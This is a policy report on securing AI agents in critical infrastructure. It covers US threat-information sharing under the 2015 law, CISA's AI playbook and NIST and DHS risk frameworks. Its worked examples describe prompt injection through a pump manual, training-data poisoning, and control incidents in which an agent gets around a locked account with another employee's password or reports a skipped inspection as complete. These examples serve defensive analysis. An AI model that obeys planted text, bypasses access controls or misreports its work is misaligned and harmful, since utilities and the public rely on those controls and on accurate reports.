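# Security requirements for AI agents in critical infrastructure, and how governments and operators share threat information

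## Critical infrastructure, AI agents and the bodies that set the rules

Critical infrastructure consists of systems, such as power, water, hospitals and banking, whose failure would seriously harm a country's security, economy or public health. The companies and public bodies that run these systems (operators) have begun to use AI agents. These are AI systems, usually built on a language model, that pursue a goal by choosing and taking actions through software tools. An agent can sort a utility's repair requests or check a bank's payment instructions with little human help, but it can also make a mistake or fall under an attacker's control while it has access to systems that many people depend on. Governments have responded with advice, some binding law, and arrangements through which they and operators warn each other of threats.

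The US government sorts critical infrastructure into 16 sectors: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defense industry, emergency services, energy, financial services, food and agriculture, government facilities, health care, information technology, nuclear power and materials, transportation, and water. Private companies own most of it. The private share is often put at 85 percent, but the origin of that figure is unclear, and the share varies a lot by sector. Most Americans get their water from a public utility, while nearly all banks and chemical plants are private. The federal government therefore has to persuade or compel owners to secure their systems, and it often learns of an attack only because an owner reports it.

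### Office computers and control computers

Operators run two kinds of computer system. Information technology (IT) does business work such as email, billing and patient records. Operational technology (OT) monitors or controls physical equipment. In a water plant, for example, a sensor measures the chlorine level, and a small industrial computer compares the reading with a target and opens or closes a valve to correct the dose. Staff watch from a control room and can change the target.

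When an office system fails, people usually lose data, money or time, but a wrong command in operational technology (OT) can injure someone or break a machine. In a 2007 test, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator using only commands that opened and closed its circuit breakers at the wrong moments.

OT is also harder to update. An office laptop can restart overnight to install a security update, but a turbine or a treatment plant often cannot stop. Operators wait for a planned outage, which may be many months away, and may skip updates the manufacturer has not tested. Much of this equipment stays in service for decades, and many older control systems accept a command without checking who sent it.

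Office and plant systems depend on each other. When criminals locked business computers at Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel carrier, in May 2021, the company shut down the pipeline for days as a precaution. An AI agent that works only in the office can therefore disrupt the plant.

### What an AI agent consists of

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines AI agents as systems that interact with an environment, receive information and act on their own to pursue a specified goal. It is a joint paper by the US standards institute (NIST), the signals-intelligence agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA). ("Super intelligence" has been the federal government's official term for AI since September 2026.) Agents typically consist of at least one generative model and "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools.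 Larger systems contain several sub-agents and more software to coordinate them.

In an agent that plans maintenance for a water utility, the model takes in text and produces more text. The instructions set the agent's task and limits, such as scheduling pump repairs and never ordering parts above a certain price. Its tools might be a search of the pump records, a calendar and an email account, and its permissions determine what those tools can access. Its memory holds notes from earlier steps or days.

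The agent works in a loop. The scaffolding sends the model the instructions, the task and the relevant notes. The model returns text that names a tool and how to use it, such as a search for pumps overdue for service. The scaffolding runs the search, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until the model gives a final answer or a limit stops the loop. Only ordinary software accesses the pump records directly, through an account that the utility controls, so a permission set on that account still holds when the model goes wrong. A limit that exists only in the instructions is weaker, because it depends on the model following it.

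### Why agents need different protection

Agents are less predictable than ordinary software. A conventional industrial controller gives the same output for the same input, and engineers can test it against a list of cases. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, and a small change in wording can lead to a different action. These differences accumulate over a long task. NIST, NSA and CISA say that incidents involving agents raise questions beyond established cybersecurity practice because agents are nondeterministic and can act alone.

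Attackers can also steer an agent by planting instructions in text it will read, a technique called prompt injection. It works because the model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them. For example, an attacker could hide an instruction in a supplier's pump manual, in white type on a white page, to email the utility's network plans to an outside address. Developers train models to ignore such instructions and filter the models' input, but neither measure is guaranteed to work.

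The three agencies distinguish this kind of attack from misconduct that starts with the agent. They define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits without direction from the operator or an attacker. An agent causes a control incident if it gets around a locked account because the lock blocked its task, but not if it leaks the network plans because it followed an instruction an attacker planted. The two problems need different fixes, since filtering hostile text would not stop an agent from getting around the lock.

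An agent can issue dozens of commands in the time a person takes to review one. If staff must approve every step, the operator loses much of the time the agent was supposed to save, and people who approve long lists tend to stop reading them. It is more workable to require human approval only for actions that are hard to undo and to use automatic limits for the rest. Attackers gain the same speed by using their own agents, as operators found in autumn 2026.

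Least privilege, a rule much older than AI, addresses some of these problems by giving a user or program only the access its task needs. The maintenance agent could read pump records but not change them, and draft an order for parts but not send it. This limits the damage that an error or a planted instruction can do, though it doesn't make the agent more reliable. The agencies list least privilege first among their technical controls, and also advise developers to restrict an agent's network access, where possible, to a strict list of approved destinations.

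The rule is harder to apply to an agent than to a payroll program. An agent is meant to handle tasks whose steps nobody has written out beforehand, so its operator has to guess what access it will need. Granting broad access is easier for everyone until something goes wrong. The first joint government guidance on agents, from spring 2026, sorts the dangers into five categories.

### How far operators use agents

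Good figures for infrastructure operators alone are scarce. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed nearly 2,000 people across many industries in mid-2025 for *The State of AI in 2025*. Of these, 23 percent said their organization was scaling up AI agents somewhere in the business, and another 39 percent said it had begun experimenting with them. In any single business function, no more than 10 percent were scaling them up. Health care and telecommunications, both critical sectors, were among the industries reporting the most use. These numbers are probably too low for late 2026, and they are weak evidence about power or water companies.

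The clearest examples come from office systems. BNY, a large US bank, told the *Wall Street Journal* in June 2025 that it had dozens of "digital employees", agents with their own logins that did jobs such as fixing weaknesses in code and validating payment instructions. These agents don't control machinery, but they still need close limits because a bank may not be able to recover a payment sent in error.

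AI near physical controls has a longer history, mostly with a different kind of software. In early 2022, a program from the industrial firm Yokogawa controlled a distillation process at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days. It had learned to adjust valves by trial and error in simulation. The program had one narrow job and read only measurements, so an attacker had no text in which to plant an instruction. An agent built on a language model is more flexible, but it reads text that could contain such instructions. The cautious way to use one in a plant is as an adviser that reads data from the equipment and suggests a step, while a person gives the command.

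Public research money is going into more ambitious uses. The Department of Energy has made awards under the Genesis Mission, a federal program that applies AI to science. One project is a "multi-agent AI expert" for reasoning about what lies underground (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). NIST (2026) joined the program in August through its centers for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure. These research efforts do not show that utilities have put agents in charge of equipment.

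The October 2026 paper's examples of control incidents include agents "manipulating physical actuators in unauthorized ways". Actuators are parts, such as valves or motors, that move something. The agencies offer this as an illustration and report no such event. Nozomi Networks' *Applying CAISSI Super Intelligence Incident Readiness Guidance to OT* applies the same practices to industrial systems and emphasizes keeping an inventory of equipment and spotting unusual activity. Nozomi sells products for both, so its interest in the subject is weak evidence that operators already run agents in industrial systems.

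### The bodies that set the rules

Three federal agencies write most of the US advice on the security of AI agents. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, warns operators of threats and helps them respond. It can order civilian federal agencies to fix their systems, but it mostly advises private operators. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects military and classified networks. Its Super Intelligence Security Center, formerly the AI Security Center, joined the other two agencies in October 2026 to issue the practices on incidents.

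The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, writes technical standards and measurement methods but does not enforce companies' use of them. Its AI center is the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of AI abilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. It also examines foreign systems for backdoors. The center is also meant to guard US technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, although its test results might give those governments reasons to regulate.

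Each sector also has a lead federal agency, such as the Department of Energy for power, the Environmental Protection Agency for water, the Department of Health and Human Services for hospitals and the Treasury for finance. A lead agency does not necessarily regulate its sector. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry body, drafts reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves and enforces them. The Transportation Security Administration can issue security directives to pipeline companies, and several bank supervisors examine how banks manage their technology. Operators in other sectors face much lighter federal demands.

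In the United Kingdom, the National Cyber Security Centre advises operators, and the AI Security Institute tests advanced models. The Australian Signals Directorate advises operators through its Australian Cyber Security Centre. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency advises operators and supervises the owners of essential computer systems. In the European Union, the European Commission proposes laws and oversees the most capable general-purpose AI models. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives technical advice, and national authorities supervise most operators.

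### Advice and obligation

Voluntary guidance is official advice that no one is legally required to follow. A binding rule is a law, regulation or directive that the authorities can punish organizations for breaking. Both can cover the same precaution. CISA cannot fine a utility for ignoring its advice on passwords, but a power company that breaks a mandatory grid standard on access to control systems can face a penalty of more than a million dollars per violation per day.

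The October 2026 practices are voluntary, and NIST, NSA and CISA wrote them mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies say the practices may also apply to organizations that deploy such agents, so a hospital or a water company could use them but is not the main audience. The agencies expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details, which favors guidance because an agency can revise it far faster than a regulation. However, organizations don't have to report whether they follow the guidance, so the agencies have no easy way to learn how many do.

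Guidance can gain force later. A regulator may copy it into a rule, a customer may write it into a contract, and a court may consult it when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. A binding rule can apply to an AI agent without mentioning AI. For example, a law that limits which accounts may change the settings in a substation also covers an account that an agent uses.

### Why US documents say "super intelligence"

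On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directing executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy papers. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Trump's earlier order of June 2, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the old term in its title.

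The order gives the new term, SI, the meaning US law already gives artificial intelligence, which is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by people. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, got 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Dickey pointed out in *AI by any other name?* that the existing legal definitions stand in the meantime. AI companies generally use "superintelligence" to mean a still hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, but a federal paper on SI may concern an ordinary AI system, such as one that sorts invoices.

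NIST's AI center began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. After the September order it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name the joint paper of October 16 already uses. Its work changed little. The Department of Commerce's description of CAISI lists much the same tasks as the description of CAISSI, in nearly the same words, with "AI" in place of "SI".

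Use of the new term remains uneven. In December 2026 Giella found both terms on the websites of the State and Energy Departments, so operators searching for federal advice on agents have to look under both. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has told state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to do the same.

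## How government and companies came to share threat information, 2015 to January 2025

When an operator reports an attack, the government can warn others in time to block the same attacker. But until 2015, US companies had several legal reasons not to report attacks.

### Why companies hesitated

If a company reported an attack, customers whose data had leaked or shareholders whose stock had fallen could use the report as evidence against it in court. Sharing details of an attack could also violate privacy law, since traces of an attack often appear in customers' messages. Antitrust authorities might suspect competitors who compared notes on security of colluding, and a regulator could base an enforcement case on a report. Companies also feared for their reputations, because anyone can request federal records and a journalist or a rival might obtain the report.

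*America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), an essay from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives an early example of the harm that can result when threat information isn't shared. In May 2000, an information-sharing body for the financial industry knew about the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the government did but did not directly alert federal agencies. The virus later reached an estimated 10 percent of the world's internet-connected devices. The essay does not establish that legal fears caused the delay.

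The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had already reduced the antitrust problem in April 2014, when they announced that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. But a policy statement does not bind courts, and private plaintiffs can also bring antitrust suits.

Companies also have an economic reason not to share threat information, even when the law protects them. The company that reports pays for the analysts and lawyers, while others get most of the benefit.

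### What the 2015 sharing law protects

Congress enacted the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (the 2015 sharing law) on December 18, 2015. Sharing under the law is voluntary, and it protects companies that meet its requirements for what they share and how they share it.

The law covers two kinds of information. The first, a cyber threat indicator, is information "necessary to describe or identify" an attack or a weakness. The definition in the U.S. Code (2017) includes hostile probing of a network, methods of defeating a security control, vulnerabilities, tricks that make a legitimate user help the attacker, and the harm an incident caused. It also includes "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat", unless another law forbids its disclosure. A typical indicator is the internet address from which malicious software receives commands.

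A defensive measure is an action, device or technique that detects, prevents or reduces a threat, such as a firewall rule that blocks that address. The term excludes anything that destroys or substantially harms another party's system without that party's consent, so the law does not authorize hacking back.

The definition of "information system" expressly includes industrial control systems, so a report about the controllers in a pumping station can qualify. The definition of "private entity" includes state and local governments that supply electricity, gas or water, which extends the protection from lawsuits to public water utilities.

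*Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, a section of the U.S. Code, allows a company to share indicators and defensive measures with other companies or the federal government for a cybersecurity purpose. It applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so privacy statutes do not prevent the sharing. Before sharing an indicator, the company must remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat, either by reviewing the indicator or by using software. With a fraudulent email, it would keep the sender's address and the malicious link but delete the name of the employee who received it. The company has to remove only what it knows at the time to be personal information, so a careless review could leave some in.

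Each of the other obstacles has its own provision:

- **Lawsuits.** Courts must promptly dismiss a suit against a private entity for sharing or receiving an indicator in accordance with the law. Customers can still sue over the poor security that let the attacker in.
- **Antitrust.** Companies may exchange indicators and help each other prevent or investigate attacks. Price fixing remains illegal.
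- **Public disclosure.** Agencies must withhold shared indicators from anyone who requests them under federal, state or local records laws. The company also keeps its trade secrets and any legal privilege.
- **Regulators.** No federal, state, tribal or local government may use a shared indicator to regulate a company's lawful activities, including by an enforcement action. Officials may use indicators to inform new cybersecurity regulations.

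To be protected from lawsuits under the U.S. Code, a company that shares threat information with the federal government must generally go through the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The exceptions are follow-up discussions of an indicator already shared and communications with the company's own regulator. A bank that emails a new indicator straight to the FBI therefore probably loses this protection, though it keeps the others. The law also creates no duty to warn anyone or to act on an indicator received, so a company does not take on a new legal risk by joining.

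A regulator can't build a case on a threat indicator that an operator has shared, but it can still learn the same facts from an inspection or from a report that a separate rule requires.

Federal agencies may use the indicators for cybersecurity and for some other purposes, including responding to specific threats of death or serious economic harm, protecting children, and prosecuting fraud, espionage or the theft of trade secrets. The law's breadth worried privacy advocates in 2015. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which compiles the findings of seven inspectors general, found no known harm to privacy in 2023 and 2024. This is only partly reassuring, because a person whose data an agency wrongly passed on might never find out.

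The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice first published guidance for companies in February 2016. A later version from CISA (2023) adds more examples of what companies may share.

### The automated exchange and how much companies used it

The law required DHS to build a system that accepts indicators in real time and automatically passes them to the other main federal agencies. CISA runs the system, called Automated Indicator Sharing, which opened in 2016 and is free to use. A participant's computer sends an indicator in a standard format, and the system distributes it to the other participants. Their security software can then start blocking an address without waiting for a person to read a bulletin.

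The inspector general of DHS has reviewed the system every two years. These figures come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025):

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
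| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The swings in volume come mostly from single participants. In 2022 a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million items stopped sharing because of "unspecified security concerns", according to the inspector general's 2024 report, which The Record quoted. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March and supplied 89 percent of the items in the collection open to all participants. The totals are therefore a poor guide to how willing companies are to share. The number of participants, a better guide, fell by 65 percent between 2020 and 2024. The inspector general partly blamed CISA's weak efforts to recruit new members.

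Volume is also a poor measure of usefulness, because attackers change addresses often and a list of outdated ones protects nobody. DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information. For the 2025 review, the inspector general contacted 135 participants. Only 10 replied, none of them a federal agency, and those who gave their views called the system useful. The system costs about $1 million a month to run.

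Other reviews are more favorable. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), from the investigative arm of Congress, concluded that the law had "positively contributed" to sharing, and noted that outside organizations previously had no readily available way to share threat information. Its evidence is mainly that agencies wrote the required procedures, built the tools and handled the data properly, which does not show how many attacks the sharing prevented.

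The automated system is only one channel for sharing threat information. IC OIG reported that the FBI sends alerts to companies and that the Department of Energy runs a program in which devices at the edge of participants' networks collect indicators. Officials also share a good deal by email and in meetings, so weak use of the automated system doesn't mean that sharing as a whole was weak. CISA stopped sharing classified indicators in 2024, after deciding that the results didn't justify the technology and staff required.

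### Sharing within a sector

Many operators would rather share threat information with their peers than with the government. They can do so through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a membership organization for companies in one sector. The first ISACs followed a 1998 presidential directive, and today banks, hospitals, electric utilities and water systems each have one. Most charge members a fee and employ analysts.

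Suppose a hospital finds malicious software in an email attachment. It sends the health sector's ISAC the file's digital fingerprint, a short code that identifies the file. The ISAC's analysts compare it with other reports, remove the hospital's name and alert the other members. If the hospital agrees, they also pass the fingerprint to CISA. Other hospitals can search their systems for the file within hours. Sharing works best for members with staff who can act on an alert, and many small water utilities lack such staff.

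The 2015 sharing law protects exchanges among companies as well as those with the government. A CNAS essay credits the law with the growth of ISACs. Its main support is a letter from industry groups that benefit from the law, and one of its three authors runs a threat-sharing organization. Still, companies are well placed to know what their own lawyers allow.

A company that shares a warning also wants to control who sees it. The Traffic Light Protocol is a set of labels for this purpose, maintained by an international association of incident response teams. The sender chooses the label:

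- **Red:** only the individual recipients may see the information.
- **Amber:** recipients may share it within their own organization and with clients who need it to protect themselves. A stricter version, "amber+strict", excludes the clients.
- **Green:** recipients may share it within their community, such as other operators in the sector, but may not publish it.
- **Clear:** anyone may share it.

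A recipient who wants to share information more widely than its label allows has to ask the sender. The protocol is a convention, and the usual penalty for ignoring a label is that others stop sharing information with the recipient. The 2015 sharing law may give labels some legal force, because it requires companies that receive an indicator to obey lawful restrictions the sender placed on it. That duty does not cover federal agencies, which have their own handling rules.

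Neither the law nor the labels fully protected conversations between operators and officials. When a federal agency seeks advice from a group of outsiders, the Federal Advisory Committee Act normally requires it to announce the meetings, open them to the public and release the records. Meeting openly could reveal weaknesses to attackers, such as which substations would be easiest to disable. In 2006 DHS therefore created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) and exempted it from those requirements. Operators and officials could then discuss weaknesses in private and agree on joint advice. Closed meetings also make it harder for the public to see when companies are lobbying for lighter rules. DHS ended the council in March 2025.

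### The JCDC playbook for AI incidents

None of these arrangements was designed for AI. CISA began to adapt them through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the group it set up in 2021 to work with companies and foreign partners.

JCDC started with two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imaginary emergency. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry attended the first, a four-hour session at a Microsoft office in Virginia in June 2024. They worked through an attack on a system that used AI, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. The exercise covered incidents that "actually or imminently jeopardize the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of an AI system, or of connected systems and data, and that disrupt the AI system's behavior enough to require intervention.

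The second exercise, that September, tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and with infrastructure organizations that were adopting AI in their operations. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists aims that include finding gaps in response plans and learning what information each side needs from the other. Such an exercise can reveal that participants don't know whom to call, but not whether a company would report a real incident once its lawyers were involved.

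CISA published the result, the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), on January 14, 2025. Its fact sheet describes voluntary guidance for AI developers, providers and users. CISA asks JCDC's partners to share information "early and often", both routinely as they notice malicious activity or trends and after a particular incident or discovery of a weakness. Other organizations can use the same guidance and email JCDC.

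For incidents and weaknesses there is a checklist with nine groups of questions. Most would suit any cyberattack: what happened, how staff detected it, which addresses and files were involved, who suffered harm, who might be responsible and what the organization has done about it. Several are specific to AI:

- the model's name, version, architecture, source and task, and what is known about its training data
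- any agent platform, assistant or outside service in use
- the external systems to which the model may have had direct access
- the hostile prompt, together with the response that shows the attack worked
- the type of attack on the AI, using if possible the terms of ATLAS, a public catalog of such attacks from the research organization MITRE
- the repair, such as a return to an earlier version of the model.

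The question about external systems is probably the most useful one for an agent, because the damage an agent can do depends on which systems it can reach. CISA sensibly accepts incomplete reports, since few operators know the architecture of a model they rent.

The playbook excludes fairness, ethics and "AI safety", by which CISA means risks to human life, health, property or the environment. It tells organizations to handle safety risks under their own procedures. Leaving out safety keeps the playbook short but makes it a poor fit for infrastructure. If an attacker gets an agent to recommend a dangerous dose of chlorine, the playbook covers the break-in but not the threat to people's health.

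### One report from start to finish

Suppose a water utility's maintenance agent follows an instruction hidden in a pump manual and emails the network plans to an outside address. An engineer notices the email the next morning.

The utility disables the agent's email account and saves the records. Its staff then fill in what they can of the checklist: the outside address, the time, the hidden text, the agent's response, the model and agent platform, and the systems the agent could reach. They delete the name of the technician whose mailbox the agent used, because it has nothing to do with the threat. They label the report amber to keep it within organizations that need it.

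A utility can send information about an attack through CISA's encrypted web form. If it is a JCDC partner, it should also email its JCDC contact. If the utility has found a way to repeat the attack that isn't yet public, CISA prefers to receive that through its separate process for reporting vulnerabilities, because the details are sensitive.

CISA first assesses how urgent the report is. Its analysts then check the claims, remove the utility's identity and add what they know from other sources. They might find that another utility has reported the same address, or ask a JCDC partner such as the agent platform's developer for help. CISA can then warn other likely victims, share a way to detect the hidden text, work with companies to shut down the attacker's address, or publish an advisory. It may do several at once, within the limits of the amber label. To publish an advisory, CISA would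 need the utility's consent to change the label to clear, or would have to use information from elsewhere.

The utility may get nothing back, because the 2015 sharing law does not entitle it to similar information in return for an indicator, and the playbook sets no deadline for a reply. The utility's legal protection depends on what it shares. The address and the hidden text easily fit the definition of an indicator, and a filter that blocks the text is a defensive measure. Details of the model are probably covered if another operator needs them to recognize the weakness, but general remarks about how the utility manages its suppliers probably are not.

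### Whether AI-specific information counts

According to the playbook, the law covers AI-related information to the extent that it qualifies as an indicator or a defensive measure. To decide what qualifies, companies have to use definitions from 2015, which Congress has since moved to another section of the code without clarifying how they apply to AI.

Planted instructions fit the definition of an indicator most easily. The definition includes "a method of defeating a security control or exploitation of a security vulnerability", and the U.S. Code defines a vulnerability as "any attribute of hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help defeat a security control. A model's failure to separate its operator's instructions from the text it reads is an attribute of software. Another clause covers methods of tricking "a user with legitimate access" into unwittingly helping an attacker.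 An agent with its own account resembles such a user, though Congress was presumably thinking of people.

The hidden text in the pump manual should qualify as an attribute of a threat even if the utility set no limits on the agent, because the theft of the plans is an "unauthorized effort" against the confidentiality of information. A lawyer could still argue that the text defeated no control, because the agent already had permission to send email. That argument is weak if the utility had told the agent not to disclose its plans, since the law counts management and operational controls as well as technical ones. It is stronger if the utility set no limits.

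It is harder to tell whether the law covers poisoned data. An attacker "poisons" a model by planting examples in its training data, for instance so that it ignores a certain kind of alarm. If the attacker broke into the operator's systems to change the data, the law plainly applies, because it protects the integrity of stored information. But if the attacker posted the examples on a public website and the developer collected them from there, it is less clear what was unauthorized. The definition of a threat also excludes actions that the First Amendment protects, which may include those of artists who openly alter their pictures to spoil models that train on them without permission.

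The better argument for coverage is that if the poison left a hidden weakness in the finished model that could help someone get past a security control, that weakness is a vulnerability however it arose. The operator could then share a description of it and enough samples for others to recognize it. Sharing the entire data set would be riskier, because an indicator includes only what is "necessary" to describe or identify the problem, and the set may contain personal information. Data that is merely wrong or out of date would not qualify.

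The most doubtful case is a control incident, which involves no attacker. Suppose the maintenance agent gets around a locked account by using another employee's password. The definition of a threat requires an "action" that may result in an "unauthorized effort" to harm a system's security, but it does not expressly require a human attacker, so the agent's use of the password arguably fits. The utility has a stronger claim to share how the agent got the password, because that is a vulnerability no matter who exploits it.

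However, "effort" suggests intent to do harm, and the rest of the definition is about hostile outsiders. The agent was also working for the utility, on a system it had permission to use. A company that wanted to warn others of the model's general tendency to get around locks would have a weaker case than one that described a particular flaw. An agent that skips half of an inspection and reports it complete could endanger a plant, but a warning about it would probably fall outside the law because the agent defeated no security control.

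A court would settle these points only after someone had shared information and been sued, so a cautious company has reason not to disclose new kinds of failure. The CNAS essay argues that this uncertainty already discourages sharing, and notes that the DHS guidance on the law, even after a November 2025 update, does not mention AI. It proposes that Congress explicitly name some AI threats. One is distillation, in which a competitor sends a model many queries and uses the answers to train its own. The competitor may be a paying customer who hasn't broken into any system, and the 2015 definition of a threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service.

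## Risk management for AI in infrastructure, from the first frameworks to industrial control, 2023 to December 2025

An operator can do little with a warning about an AI system if it doesn't know where it runs such systems or who is allowed to switch them off. Working that out in advance is part of risk management. US agencies gave advice on managing the risks of AI in general in 2023, of AI in infrastructure in 2024, and, with foreign partners, of AI in industrial control in December 2025.

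### NIST's four functions

NIST released its *AI Risk Management Framework* on January 26, 2023, as voluntary guidance for any organization that builds, buys or uses AI. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. A rare fault that could contaminate a town's water may therefore deserve more attention than a weekly invoicing error.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions:

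- **Govern:** senior managers decide how much risk the organization will accept and who answers for it. They also see that someone keeps a list of the AI systems in use and plans how to retire them.
- **Map:** staff write down what a system is for, where it will work, which outside products it depends on and whom it could harm. They then make a first decision on whether to go ahead.
- **Measure:** staff test the system before deployment, under conditions like those of real use, and keep testing it in operation. They record any risk they have no way to measure.
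- **Manage:** the organization ranks the risks and decides whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one. It gives someone the means and the duty to shut down a system that misbehaves.

The water utility's maintenance agent, for example, reads pump records and suppliers' manuals and schedules repairs. To govern it, the utility puts its head of operations in charge and rules that no AI system may take a pump out of service. When the utility maps the risks, it finds that the agent depends on a rented model and reads documents written by outsiders. To measure the risks, engineers run the agent on last year's records, compare its choices with their own, and hide instructions in a few test manuals. The agent obeys one of the hidden instructions. The utility manages that risk by removing the agent's ability to send email, and accepts that some repair schedules will be poor.

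A single approval before launch would not cover much of what changes afterward. Suppose the utility tests and approves the agent in March. In May the developer replaces the model with a newer version, which chooses different actions when given the same records. In July the utility installs new pumps that the old records do not describe. In September a manager who wants faster deliveries gives the agent an email account. The March test now provides little evidence about the running system. The hidden instruction did no damage while the agent could only search and schedule, but it could now lead the agent to email the network plans to a stranger.

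Risks can grow even if nobody changes the system, because attackers find new wording that gets past a filter or staff stop checking schedules after a long run of good ones. NIST therefore calls for risk management that is "continuous, timely, and performed throughout the AI system lifecycle", and EU law requires this for some systems. NIST leaves the frequency of reviews to each organization. A sensible utility would retest at fixed intervals and after any change of model, tool or equipment, since a yearly review could leave a new problem undetected for months.

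The utility does not control all of these changes. A developer can alter a rented model without the customer noticing, so NIST advises organizations to monitor the ready-made models they build on and to prepare for the failure of high-risk systems from outside suppliers.

The framework's four functions contain 72 more specific outcomes. NIST says they are not a checklist, and organizations may choose among them. A small clinic and a large bank can therefore both use the framework, but a customer learns very little from a supplier's statement that it "follows the NIST framework." NIST also publishes examples of organizations using the framework, which are evidence that people find it useful but not that their AI systems fail less often.

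The framework has changed less than the politics around it. NIST added a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. A year later the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. Its emblem still has the words govern, map, measure and manage.

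### Who should do what: the 2024 framework

NIST's cycle works best when one organization controls the whole system, which is unusual for AI in infrastructure. A utility may rent an agent from a software firm that rents the model from a developer, which runs it in another company's data center. Each company can easily assume that another has checked for risks.

DHS tried to divide up the work in its "Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure". According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the department announced these voluntary recommendations, which build on President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, on November 14, 2024. The idea came from the department's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, a panel that included company heads and civil rights leaders. The board had found that everyone in the AI supply chain needed clear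 guidance, according to HSDL's *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*.

DHS sorted the risks into three classes, which CISA had worked out for guidelines earlier in 2024. IBM's *Inside the DHS’s AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure* describes them:

- **Attacks using AI:** someone uses AI to plan, automate or enlarge an attack, for instance by writing convincing fraudulent emails to a utility's engineers.
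- **Attacks on AI systems:** someone interferes with an AI system that supports infrastructure, for instance by feeding it false data or planting instructions.
- **Failures of design and implementation:** the AI system does harm without an attacker, because people planned, built or maintained it badly.

An operator cannot prevent the first class by avoiding AI, since criminals may use AI against a plant that has none. The other two apply only to operators that have adopted AI. A control incident, which involves no attacker, fits best under design failures, although in 2024 DHS was thinking mostly of simpler malfunctions.

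The recommendations differ for each of the five groups:

- **Cloud and computing providers** should vet their suppliers, restrict access to their systems and guard their data centers. They should also look out for unusual activity and give customers a clear way to report it.
- **AI developers** should build in security from the start, test models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses, and support independent assessments of models that pose a heightened risk to infrastructure.
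- **Operators** should include AI in their existing cybersecurity, protect customers' data when they adapt a model, and tell the public how they use AI. They should also monitor how AI systems perform and share the results with developers and researchers.
- **Civil society**, which here includes universities and consumer advocates, should help write standards and study how to test AI for infrastructure.
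- **Governments** should support responsible use of AI, improve standards and cooperate with other countries.

The request that operators share results was probably the most valuable. Biometric Update's *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure* says the sharing is meant to improve understanding of how models behave in real use. A developer can test a model on thousands of sample repair schedules without learning that it confuses two kinds of valve at a particular plant. But an operator that reports such a mistake reveals information about its equipment.

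The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) considered the framework more targeted than earlier federal advice. The framework gave operators questions to ask their suppliers, but no power to demand answers. A large bank might get a developer to agree to an independent assessment, but a rural water district has to accept the standard contract. Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) noted the lack of comprehensive regulation.

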